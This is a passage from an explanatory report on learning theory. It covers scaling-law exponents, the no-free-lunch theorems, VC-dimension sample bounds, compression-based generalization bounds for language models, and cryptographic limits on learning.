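| Training sequences | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk on the graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text generated from how often pairs of English tokens occur together | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
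| English web text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The data clearly affect the exponents, although the exponent for the amount of data changes little after the first step. The random walk also gives evidence that the method matters. The paper's mathematics shows that if a program tallied how often each point follows each other point, its reducible loss would fall in inverse proportion to the amount of data, an exponent of 1. The transformer had an exponent of 0.75 on the same task. The tally has a better inductive bias because its designer knows that only the current point matters, while the transformer has to learn this from the data.

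*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) traced slow progress to the last stage of a language model, where the network gives every possible next token a score and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To give one token a probability near 1, the network must make that token's score much larger than the others. As the probability approaches 1, each training step changes the scores less.

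They isolated the effect by training a one-layer network with 32 inputs and 128 possible outputs to imitate a second network with fixed weights. The loss fell quickly, roughly exponentially, when the second network's probabilities were nearly even. When those probabilities were sharply peaked, as probabilities for the next word of a text often are, the loss fell as a power law whose exponent settled at the same value no matter how sharp the peaks became.

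A short calculation gives the value. Write each score as β times a fixed number, so that training only has to increase β. The network is undecided only where the two highest of those numbers lie within about 1/β of each other. Such near-ties make up a share of cases proportional to 1/β, and so the loss is proportional to 1/β as well. Training changes β at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is 1/β². Hence, for training time t,

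dβ/dt ∝ 1/β², so β ∝ t^(1/3) and loss ∝ t^(−1/3)

Halving the loss takes 8 times as many training steps. In the small network, β grew as t^0.38, close to the predicted exponent of one third. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, fitted the exponent to four Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and found values between 0.31 and 0.37. The law describes only the middle of training. Once the network nearly matches its target, the loss should fall exponentially.

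Liu and Gore add two more mechanisms. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere, and the loss from this interference is inversely proportional to the network's width. Its layers also do similar work and average out each other's errors, which makes another part of the loss inversely proportional to depth. The number of parameters grows as width squared times depth, so if width and depth grow together, these losses fall in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of parameters. If the exponent for data is the same and compute is proportional to parameters times data, reducible loss falls in inverse proportion to the sixth root of compute. Halving it then takes 2⁶ = 64 times the compute, which is within the range of 50 to 90 from the fitted curves.

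The agreement is encouraging but not decisive, since exponents near one third were already known from those fits. The theory also gives a data exponent roughly twice the one Cagnetta and colleagues measured. Liu and Gore suggest that both may be right at different stages of training. The statistics of the text could determine how fast error falls early on, when predictions are still vague, and softmax could determine it later.

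If softmax is the bottleneck, we can infer little about language from how slowly error falls. In the one-layer network, an optimiser that enlarged all the weights by a fixed percentage at each step would make β grow exponentially and the loss shrink exponentially. This may not work in a full language model, which also has to learn which tokens should get high scores. But the one-layer case shows that a power law can come from how a network approaches an answer, even when the answer is not hard to find.

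### What an average conceals

If a trained model gets k independent attempts at a problem and solves it with probability p each time, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially with k. Yet researchers who averaged over sets of problems had found that failure shrinks only as a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the discrepancy by how p varies between problems.

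Suppose that p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts, which is the average of (1 − p)^k, is then exactly 1/(k + 1). It reaches 1% after 99 attempts and 0.1% after 999. A typical problem in the set, with p = 0.5, has only about a one in a million chance of remaining unsolved after 20 attempts. More than 99% of the failures that remain after 99 attempts come from problems on which the model succeeds less than 5% of the time.

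Schaeffer and colleagues proved the general rule that average failure falls as k^(−b) if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. They checked the pattern on 128 competition mathematics problems attempted by Pythia models. Failure fell exponentially on each problem but followed a power law on average, and the distribution of success rates had the predicted tail of very hard problems.

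The aggregate exponent describes the mix of problems in the set and need not match the difficulty of any one of them, so average error can fall slowly even if the model is not progressing slowly on every problem. The mathematics resembles that of rare patterns in text, where a model learns each pattern quickly but learns slowly overall. The hard problems remain, however, and anyone who needs a system that solves nearly every problem must still supply the resources to solve them.

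### Which improvements have changed an exponent?

Unlike a change in the constant, a higher exponent saves a larger factor of compute as developers spend more. For the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, researchers trained small language models of several designs and fitted an exponent to the reducible loss of each:

| Network | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve reducible loss |
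|---|---|---|
| LSTM, the leading design before transformers | 0.067 | about 31,000 times |
| Transformer with components from around 2017 | 0.089 | about 2,400 times |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | about 1,700 times |

Replacing the LSTM with the transformer changed the scaling exponent, but years of refinements to the transformer hardly changed it, and the choice between two common optimisers also made little difference. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 times less to reach 2.5. The fitted exponents imply that this advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

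All of these models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so extrapolating from them is risky. The researchers estimate that algorithms became 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023 at the largest scales. If the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25% smaller, the estimate would fall to 485, and if it were 25% larger, the estimate would rise to about 36,000. Exponents from different studies are hard to compare. The Chinchilla team used different text and split it into tokens differently, and their compute exponent of 0.154 is further from that of this study's modern transformer than the LSTM's is. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that exponents can depend on how researchers process the data, and that the power-law form may itself be a product of restrictive curve-fitting.

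Liu and Gore take the stability among transformers as typical. They argue that current language models share one fixed set of exponents, and that new optimisers, mixtures of specialised subnetworks and similar changes will alter only the constants. LSTM language models challenge part of this view. They normally end in a softmax too but have a lower exponent, so softmax alone cannot explain the difference. However, the theory also relies on how transformers use width and depth, and it describes large, well-trained models, which these LSTMs were not. Liu and Gore accept that other designs could have better exponents.

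There is some evidence from outside ordinary text that a better method can change the exponent. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites work on networks that predict the forces between atoms, where building in the right physical symmetries changed the exponents for parameters, data and compute. Evidence from language is weaker. In *Fast and Simplex*, Roy, Chou and colleagues (2025) modified attention, the operation a transformer uses to relate tokens, so that it compares them in threes instead of pairs. They report that the exponent for parameters rose by 7% to 20% on four tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. However, each estimate comes from a line fitted to three model sizes with no allowance for a floor on error, and the smallest model did slightly worse with the new attention on three of the four tests. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, the parameter exponent rose from about 0.35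 to 0.5 in runs with a different rule for setting the initial weights and learning rates, but the two groups of runs also differed in context length and batch size.

Choosing the data could in principle do much more. Suppose an experimenter knows that a material melts somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees and tests samples to find the exact temperature. Testing n random temperatures shrinks the uncertainty roughly as 1/n, but always testing the midpoint of the remaining range halves the uncertainty each time, so it shrinks exponentially. Ben Sorscher and colleagues showed in 2022 that a good enough rule for discarding uninformative training examples can likewise make error fall exponentially instead of as a power law. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) proposes pruning data and changing the order of training for similar reasons.

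Better data has brought large gains in practice, but they do not show this pattern. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained combinations of seven model recipes and seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest text gave the same test scores as the oldest with 12 times less compute, while the newest recipe reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. These savings were measured at one small scale, so they do not show whether any exponent changed. Patel and Han think careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to absorb poor text as well as good. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a comparison at 10 to 1,000 times as much compute in which most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another.

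The largest gap in the evidence concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Patel and Han credit it with many of the gains of the past two years, but their experiment leaves it out, as do the others described here. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the move to models trained to reason was worth about 10 times the pretraining compute. That is again a multiplier, and the models need longer answers to achieve it. The result on repeated attempts suggests that if training multiplied every small success rate by 10, the effect would be the same as making 10 times as many attempts, and the exponent would not change. To raise the exponent, training would have to increase success rates by the largest factor on the problems where the model almost always fails.

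A better exponent may also be hard to recognise. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* observes that many past improvements to pretraining gave larger compute savings at larger scales. Such a method can look unremarkable, or even harmful, in the small experiments that researchers can run in large numbers, as the new attention did in the smallest of the three models. Finding better exponents may therefore take a lot of compute.

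## What do the no-free-lunch theorems rule out?

The no-free-lunch theorems are a family of results from the 1990s. The best-known version is that all learning methods are equally accurate when averaged over every conceivable problem. This seems to imply that no learner is better than any other, yet some learn far more than others from the same data. Some researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, cite the theorems as proof that a truly general learner is impossible.

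### Two theorems and the average they share

David Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the theorem for supervised learning, in which a learner sees examples with the correct labels and then predicts the labels of new inputs. The target is the function that gives the correct label for every possible input. Wolpert counted each prediction as right or wrong, and measured error only on inputs outside the training data. If every possible target is equally likely, every learner has the same expected error, including learners that ignore their data and learners that predict the opposite of every pattern they find. With two labels, that error is one half, the same as guessing.

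Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a companion result for search. A search algorithm looks for the input with the best value of some function, such as the lowest point in a landscape, by checking one input after another. For any two algorithms A and B that never check the same input twice,

Σ E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ E(Φ | f, m, B)

Both sums run over every possible function f from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of values. Here m is the number of inputs checked, and Φ is any measure of performance that depends only on the values found. Each f has equal weight, so this too is a uniform average. On average, an algorithm that always steps downhill finds low values no faster than one that always steps uphill. If all functions are equally likely, the values already seen carry no information about the rest, so it makes no difference where the algorithm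 looks next.

### A proof with eight bowls of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the learning theorem with breakfast. A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty (T) or not (N). Suppose that someone has tried five of the eight kinds. There are 2³ = 8 ways to label the other three, and all of them fit the data. The table counts the mistakes that three different predictions would make under each labelling:

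| Prediction | TTT | TTN | TNT | NTT | TNN | NTN | NNT | NNN | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| NNN | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 12 |

Each row contains 24 predictions, and exactly half are wrong. Any other row would have the same total, because each untried bowl is tasty in four of the labellings and not in the other four. This holds however the learner made its predictions and however the first five bowls tasted. The same argument works for any finite number of inputs. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) shows more generally that with k possible labels, each label is correct for an unseen input in exactly 1/k of the functions that fit the data. A learner choosing among ten labels is therefore right one time in ten on average.

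The theorem depends on how errors are scored. In an earlier working paper, Wolpert noted that learners can differ under squared error, even on a uniform average. If T is coded as 1 and N as 0, a learner that always predicts 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 on every untried bowl, while one that predicts only 0s and 1s averages 0.5. But the first learner has a lower error only because it hedges, and it has no more information about the bowls than the second.

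### A version that does not need the average

The standard textbook version of the theorem does not assume that all targets are equally likely, so it avoids the obvious objection that nobody has a reason to think they are. It concerns tasks with two labels and a training set of m examples, where m is less than half the number of possible inputs. For every learner, there is some target and some distribution of inputs for which the learner's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, although another learner would make no errors. Nearly every real task meets the condition on m, since even a ten-by-ten grid of black and white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10³⁰.

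To prove it, take 2m of the inputs and make them equally likely. After m examples, the learner has seen at most half of them. Averaged over all possible labellings, it gets half of the unseen inputs wrong, so its error on the whole set averages at least 1/4. Some labelling must be at least as bad as the average, so there is one on which the learner's expected error is at least 1/4. If the error on that labelling reached 1/8 with a probability below 1/7, the expected error would be less than

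(1/7 × 1) + (6/7 × 1/8) = 1/4

which is a contradiction. The uniform average appears in this proof only as a way of counting. It shows that a bad target exists, and nobody has to believe that the world picks targets at random.

However, showing that every learner does badly on some target is much weaker than showing that a single target is bad for every learner. The proof fixes the learner first and then picks a target on which that learner does badly. A different learner that always returned that target's labelling, whatever the data, would make no errors on it.

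To show that machines cannot learn what people can do, a sceptic would need the stronger claim, with human abilities as the target. The no-free-lunch theorems cannot support that claim, because some learner masters each target they consider. ("Has it been proved that human-level AI cannot be learned?" examines an argument that relies on arbitrary distributions.)

We also can't infer from the existence of a bad target how often a learner will meet one. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) uses a generalised form of the textbook theorem to prove limits on language models, but argues that hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, can be made extremely rare.

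Without the uniform average, a learner doesn't always have to fail on some problems to succeed on others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by the philosopher Gordon Belot on predicting infinite sequences of zeros and ones. Under several definitions of success, no computable method is best, because for each one there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and more.

### An average over worlds of noise

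Giving every labelling equal weight is equivalent to labelling each input by a fair coin toss. A drug that had cured a million patients would then have only a 50% chance of curing a new patient who differed from each of them in some recorded detail. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who called this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". People would do no better there than machines, so if the theorem ruled out artificial general intelligence, it would also rule out human intelligence.

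Hardly any of the targets in the average contain a pattern. One way to make this precise is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. A program that prints a thousand zeros can be very short, but the shortest program that prints a record of a thousand coin tosses is almost always about as long as the record. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, cite the standard bound that at most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all strings can be shortened by k bits or more. So at most 2⁻⁹⁹ (about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰) of all thousand-bit strings can be shortened to 900 bits or fewer.

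One no-free-lunch theorem follows from the link between prediction and compression. If a classifier predicts labels better than chance, one can store the corrections to its predictions in less space than the labels themselves. But the classifier must be stored too, and random labels almost never compress, so its description must take up nearly all the space saved, or more. If a classifier takes a million bits to describe and the data consist of 100 million random yes-or-no labels, it can save at most about a hundredth of a bit per label, even on its training data.

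Igel and Toussaint (2004) explain in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* that all search algorithms perform equally well on a finite set of functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if, for every function in it, the set also contains every function made by shuffling that function's values among the inputs. A collection of real maps doesn't meet this condition. Shuffling the altitudes on a map of the Alps would put summits next to valley floors at random, and no mountain range looks like that. Some search algorithms therefore do better than others on such a collection.

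Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the theorems give no reason to assume a uniform distribution over targets, but argues that they remain relevant even though the real world isn't uniform. A distribution can be non-uniform in many ways, and across all possible distributions, the algorithms again perform equally well on average. His main example compares cross-validation, in which researchers test several learning methods on data held back from training and choose the most accurate, with anti-cross-validation, in which they choose the least accurate. Wolpert argues that nobody can prove cross-validation is better without some assumption about the world.

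Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that averaging over distributions still relies on an unsupported assumption, now about how to weight the distributions, and that Wolpert needs to justify it. They also argue that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of candidate rules chosen by the user. Theory can then justify the algorithm relative to the model. The basic PAC result does this, since it holds if the true rule is among the learner's candidates. Cross-validation has a similar guarantee. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone used 20,000 held-back examples to choose among 100 million methods, the winner's accuracy on new examples would, with more than 99% probability, be within 3.4 percentage points of its test score. That makes it safe to choose among so many methods, but it does not guarantee that any of them is good.

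### The simplicity bias of neural networks

Every learner therefore needs an inductive bias, and its success depends on how well that bias fits the problems it is given. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data from very different fields tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity, and that neural networks are biased toward simple rules even in fields they weren't designed for.

"The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in ..." showed that trained networks could compress the labels of ordinary datasets, including photographs sorted into 10 or 100 categories, even when the compressed size included the network itself. Labels drawn uniformly at random could almost never be compressed this way.

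They then gave tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, to small convolutional networks built for images. Each column of the table became one pixel. Such networks look for patterns among neighbouring pixels, and here the neighbours had nothing to do with one another, yet the networks still predicted well. A bound based on compression accounts for most of their success. If a trained network compresses to K bits and was trained on n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

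error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With K = 10,000, n = 1 million and δ = 1%, the two errors differ by at most about 6 percentage points, whether the data concern images or airlines.

Another experiment used number sequences generated by short formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that needed longer formulas, and larger versions of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly. This preference could have come from the training text, so the researchers also tested untrained copies of GPT-2 with random weights. Even these produced repetitive sequences such as 0101010101 far more often than irregular ones, though training strengthened the preference.

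A single learner can also handle problems that seemed to need two different ones. Goldblum's team combined a small image network, which did well on small datasets, with a large one, which did well on large datasets, and added a penalty for relying on the large network. The combined model did well on datasets of both sizes.

These results are good evidence that one bias can suit many fields, but repetition is a crude kind of simplicity, and tables, photographs and number sequences are a small sample of what people think about. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues that an absolute justification for preferring simple rules is impossible, because any set of simple rules will fit some situations badly. The support for this preference is empirical, in that it works in this world as far as anyone has tested it.

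### Do the theorems forbid general intelligence?

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) argues from the no-free-lunch theorems that an AI able to do "literally anything computable" is infeasible, because no single algorithm works best on every problem. It also argues that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each.

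The argument is sound against that definition. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that no notion of general learning is independent of the distribution of tasks. But learned general intelligence, as defined here, requires only that a system match people on most cognitive tasks. Those tasks come from one world, which has regularities, and human brains already perform them with finite resources. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats intelligence as adapted to worlds with regularities rather than to all possible problems.

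Goldfeder and colleagues mostly object to calling a human standard "general", since people are specialised too. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, plays far worse than programs that are not hard to write. But they also reject a definition close to the human standard, broad ability at or above human level, as unachievable with finite resources, which seems wrong. Suppose we had a specialised system that matched people at each of 10,000 kinds of work. A program that passed each task to the right specialist would meet that definition, and would need roughly the same resources as all the specialists combined. The hard part would be building the specialists, and the no-free-lunch theorems do not show that any of them is impossible.

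The energy argument also assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with others. If tasks share structure, as Goldblum's experiments suggest, a general system can reuse much of what it learns. A specialist may still use less energy or perform better at its own task, but a generalist is still possible. Goldfeder and colleagues are themselves optimistic about capability. They propose aiming for an AI that can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do.

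LeCun argued publicly about this in 2025 with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, but argued that brains and AI models are still general because in theory they can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. They are right about that, and Hassabis concedes most of what the theorems prove when he assumes enough data. But people do science and build aircraft with those same limits, so a machine would not have to escape them to match people.

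### A suitable bias must be found, and may have gaps

The sceptic is still right that the mere existence of structure in the world doesn't justify any particular algorithm. As Wolpert and Macready stress, the algorithm has to match the structure. Human brains show that a bias suited to human tasks exists, but not how to build it into a machine. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce that bias. Developers work faster by trying many designs and keeping those that score well, but this works only where they have a good test.

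A rule can be simple in Kolmogorov's sense and still be one that a transformer does not find. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a standard transformer spends a bounded amount of computation on each input, so it cannot carry out many algorithms that are short to write down. On recursive problems, where parts nest inside similar parts, transformers often learn shortcuts that fail on new cases. "What can a trained network compute, and do extra steps lift the limit?" discusses how far longer reasoning helps.

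Other gaps may be harder to notice. All eight labellings of the oatmeal agree on the five bowls that someone has tried but differ on the others. A model that matches people on benchmarks may likewise differ from them on tasks that nobody has thought to test or can score reliably. The poor results in METR's November tests on tasks that call for judgement could be a gap of this kind, or they could reflect how little such work developers can score automatically during training. A system can match people on most tasks and still have some gaps, but we cannot use the theorems to predict where a given model's gaps will be, or whether they will affect work that matters.

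## How much data and computation must a learner use?

Learning theory gives more useful bounds than the no-free-lunch theorems when the rule to be learned comes from a specified class, such as all the rules that a network of a certain size can represent. We can then ask separately how many examples and how much computation a learner needs.

### The VC dimension

Theorists extend the basic PAC formula to rules with continuous settings by replacing N, the number of candidate rules, with a measure of flexibility called the VC dimension, after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class of rules shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs yes or no, some rule in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

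A rule for storing a vaccine might have the form "safe between a and b degrees". Given the temperatures 3 and 6, some range includes both, some range includes neither, some range includes only 3, and some range includes only 6, so the class of such rules shatters the pair. But it can't shatter any three temperatures, because a range that includes the lowest and highest also includes the middle one. For example, any range that includes 2 and 8 also includes 5. The VC dimension is therefore 2, even though there are infinitely many ranges.

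Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, gives the standard lower bound. Suppose that a learner must succeed for every rule in the class and every distribution of inputs, with an error ε of at most 1/8 and a chance of failure δ of at most 1/100. The number of examples it needs is at least the larger of

(d − 1)/(32ε) and ((1 − ε)/ε) × ln(1/δ)

which is of the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. Hanneke proved that a majority vote among rules fitted to overlapping parts of the data needs only a constant multiple of this, so the bound has the right form.

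The proof in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) uses a distribution in which most examples repeat the same input and so teach the learner nothing new. One of d + 1 inputs that the class shatters has probability 1 − 4ε, and the other d share the remaining 4ε equally. Because the class contains every possible labeling of these inputs, the learner gets about half of the unseen ones wrong on average, as in the textbook no-free-lunch proof. If it has seen fewer than half of the d rare inputs, the unseen ones have a total probability above 2ε, so its expected error is above ε. Only a fraction 4ε of examples show a rare input, so seeing d/2 of them takes at least d/(8ε) examples on average.

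Noisy labels increase the number of examples a learner needs. If some borrowers default and others with identical records do not, the learner can only aim to come within ε of the best rule in the class, and the number of examples grows as (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². The ε is squared because small biases are hard to detect. Telling a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from one that lands heads 49% of the time takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 tosses, and the learner may face a similar problem at each of d inputs. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the data is optimal in the noisy case, though not in the noise-free one.

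These formulas give enormous numbers of examples for large networks. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) covers networks of ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. With W weights in L layers, the VC dimension is of the order of W × L × log W. For a trillion weights in 100 layers, that is about 4 × 10¹⁵, with the unknown constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2. The lower bound is then 10¹⁵ examples for an error of 1/8 and about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ for an error of 1%. With noisy labels, coming within 1% of the best rule takes roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ examples.

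A developer who followed the Chinchilla proportions would train a model of this size on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 2 × 10¹³ tokens. The smallest of the three figures is 50 times that number, though the comparison is rough because language models are not yes-or-no classifiers and transformers contain more than ReLUs. The bound is correct, but it gives the number of examples needed to guarantee learning any rule the network can represent, on the distribution that makes that rule hardest to learn. Language is more regular than nearly all of those rules, which look like noise.

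### Networks that can memorise noise

A network's flexibility reveals little about how much data it needs, as an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed. Researchers replaced the labels in a standard collection of images with random ones and trained ordinary networks on them without changing the settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly but were wrong on 90% of new images, the error rate expected from guessing among ten categories. Yet networks of the same design, trained on the true labels, classify new images well.

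The networks can therefore produce almost any labelling of their training images, so a VC bound guarantees nothing about them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if the training procedure confined a network to a small class of simple rules, the network should have failed to fit the random labels. Explicit penalties for complexity don't explain why networks generalise either, because networks can generalise without them. How well a network generalises must depend on the data as well as on the class of rules it could represent.

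Some newer bounds take this into account by using the compressed size of the trained network, as Goldblum and colleagues did for images and tables. A network that has memorised random labels won't compress, so it gets no guarantee. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than random guessing. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, but only for models compressed so severely that they wrote ungrammatical text.

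*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts each token as an example instead of each document. Having far more examples tightens the bound enough to prove that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA2 picks the wrong next token at most 58% of the time, compared with 99.99% for guessing. The bound for the 7-billion-parameter version is lower, at 47.5%, because its compressed file is smaller. The larger model therefore has the worse bound, even though larger models predict text better.

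Later work has mostly corrected this. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) calculates that, in a typical case, the loss on new tokens exceeds the training loss of about 2 by at most 1.8. Guessing would give a loss of about 11. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a much shorter description of a model. A student model generates its own candidate training samples, a teacher trained on real data selects among them, and the description records only the selections, which take few bits wherever student and teacher already agree. By this measure, larger models needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss, and for models trained in Chinchilla proportions the guarantee improved with size.

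In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) extended the approach to models trained by practising tasks with checkable answers. Their bound depends only on the size of the change to the pretrained model, and they compressed that change by a factor of about 15,000 on average. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy came within 6–11% of the measured accuracy. This suggests that a pretrained model can learn a skill from few examples because the number it needs depends on how much the skill adds to what the model has already learned.

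Researchers cannot use any of these bounds to predict how much data a new ability will need, because they can calculate the bounds only after training and compressing a model. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained why trained models are so compressible. Lotfi and colleagues explain that the token-level bounds cover newly drawn next tokens for contexts from the training data, but do not cover new contexts.

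The worst case describes the learning of arbitrary facts quite well. Half of a telephone directory doesn't help anyone predict the other half, so a learner has to see every entry it is to know. People can't deduce telephone numbers either, so they look them up. In a related experiment, Lotfi and colleagues compressed GPT-2 models more and more heavily and found that the models lost random sequences of integers much sooner than sequences produced by short formulas.

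### Learning as code-breaking

A learner with enough data may still be unable to find the rule efficiently. Kearns and Valiant show this in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994) by treating an eavesdropper as a learner. Alice publishes a program that anyone can use to encrypt messages to her. Eve, the eavesdropper, can encrypt as many messages as she likes, and each gives her an example of an encrypted message paired with the original. If she could efficiently learn the decryption rule from these examples, she could read the messages other people send to Alice. So if the cipher is secure, no efficient learner can succeed.

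Eve can get enough data. Alice decrypts quickly with a secret key, so the decryption rule has a short description. If that description takes 10,000 bits, there are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidate rules, and by the PAC formula about 700,000 examples are enough for 99% accuracy with 99% confidence. Eve's computer can easily produce that many, but she has no feasible way to find a rule that fits them.

Kearns and Valiant then looked for the simplest classes of rules that can encode a cipher, and found that they include logical formulas, machines with a limited number of internal states, and threshold circuits (simplified neural networks) with a fixed number of layers. An efficient learner for any of these classes could break the RSA cipher, even if its predictions were only slightly better than chance. In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, Angluin and Kharitonov showed that for several such classes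 this obstacle remains even when the learner can choose its own inputs and ask for their labels.

More recent theorems cover networks much like those used in practice. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) proves that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can learn every ReLU network with two hidden layers, even when the inputs follow a normal distribution and the labels contain no errors. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves a similar result for a single hidden layer, with a small amount of noise. In the 2022 result, the difficulty comes from the network that produces the labels, not the inputs, because its weights are chosen in the proof to hide a secret.

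These results depend on unproved assumptions about ciphers, but online banking relies on similar assumptions. The results are a weak argument against learned general intelligence because people can't learn these rules from examples either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, takes the hardness results as a warning against promising that learning will succeed without any assumptions about the data. It also notes that they don't show that practical networks are unlearnable.

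### Must the learner use a particular kind of rule?

Many older hardness results make a weaker claim, which is that finding a good rule of a prescribed form is hard. The learner may still be able to predict well with a rule of another form. Suppose that a bank approves anyone who is (employed and a homeowner) or (guaranteed and free of debt). Kearns and Valiant cite a proof that finding a rule of this shape, two lists of conditions joined by "or", is NP-hard in general. But multiplying out the brackets gives an equivalent rule:

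(employed or guaranteed) and (employed or debt-free) and (homeowner or guaranteed) and (homeowner or debt-free)

This version is easy to learn. With 100 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are about 20,000 possible conditions of the form "A or B", counting negations. The learner starts with all of them, removes any condition that some approved applicant fails, and approves future applicants who meet all the remaining conditions. The resulting rule may be impossible to write as two short lists, but its predictions will be accurate once the learner has seen enough examples.

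Most NP-hardness results for training neural networks are of this weaker type. They concern finding the best weights for a network whose size is fixed in advance. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020) proves several such results and stresses that they concern worst cases and networks with far fewer units than data points. When a network has enough units to fit any labelling of its data, polynomial-time methods can bring the training error to zero. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (2014) reports that developers had found networks easier to train when they were larger than the task required.

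Training a three-unit network is NP-hard, but developers avoid that problem by using more units, so the result doesn't establish a barrier to modern AI. A larger network can still fit its training data without predicting new cases well, as the random-label results showed. It also remains subject to the cryptographic results, which hold whatever form the learner's rule takes.

### Fifty bits and a hidden subset

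Parity is the standard example of a rule that is easy to identify in principle and hard to find in practice. Each input is a random string of 50 bits, and someone has secretly chosen a subset of the positions. The label is 1 if the chosen positions contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. A random example rules out about half of the wrong subsets, so a small number of examples leaves only the right one:

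| Size of hidden subset | Possible subsets | Examples that identify it with 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19,600 | 25 |
| 10 | about 10 billion | 44 |
| 25 | about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 57 |

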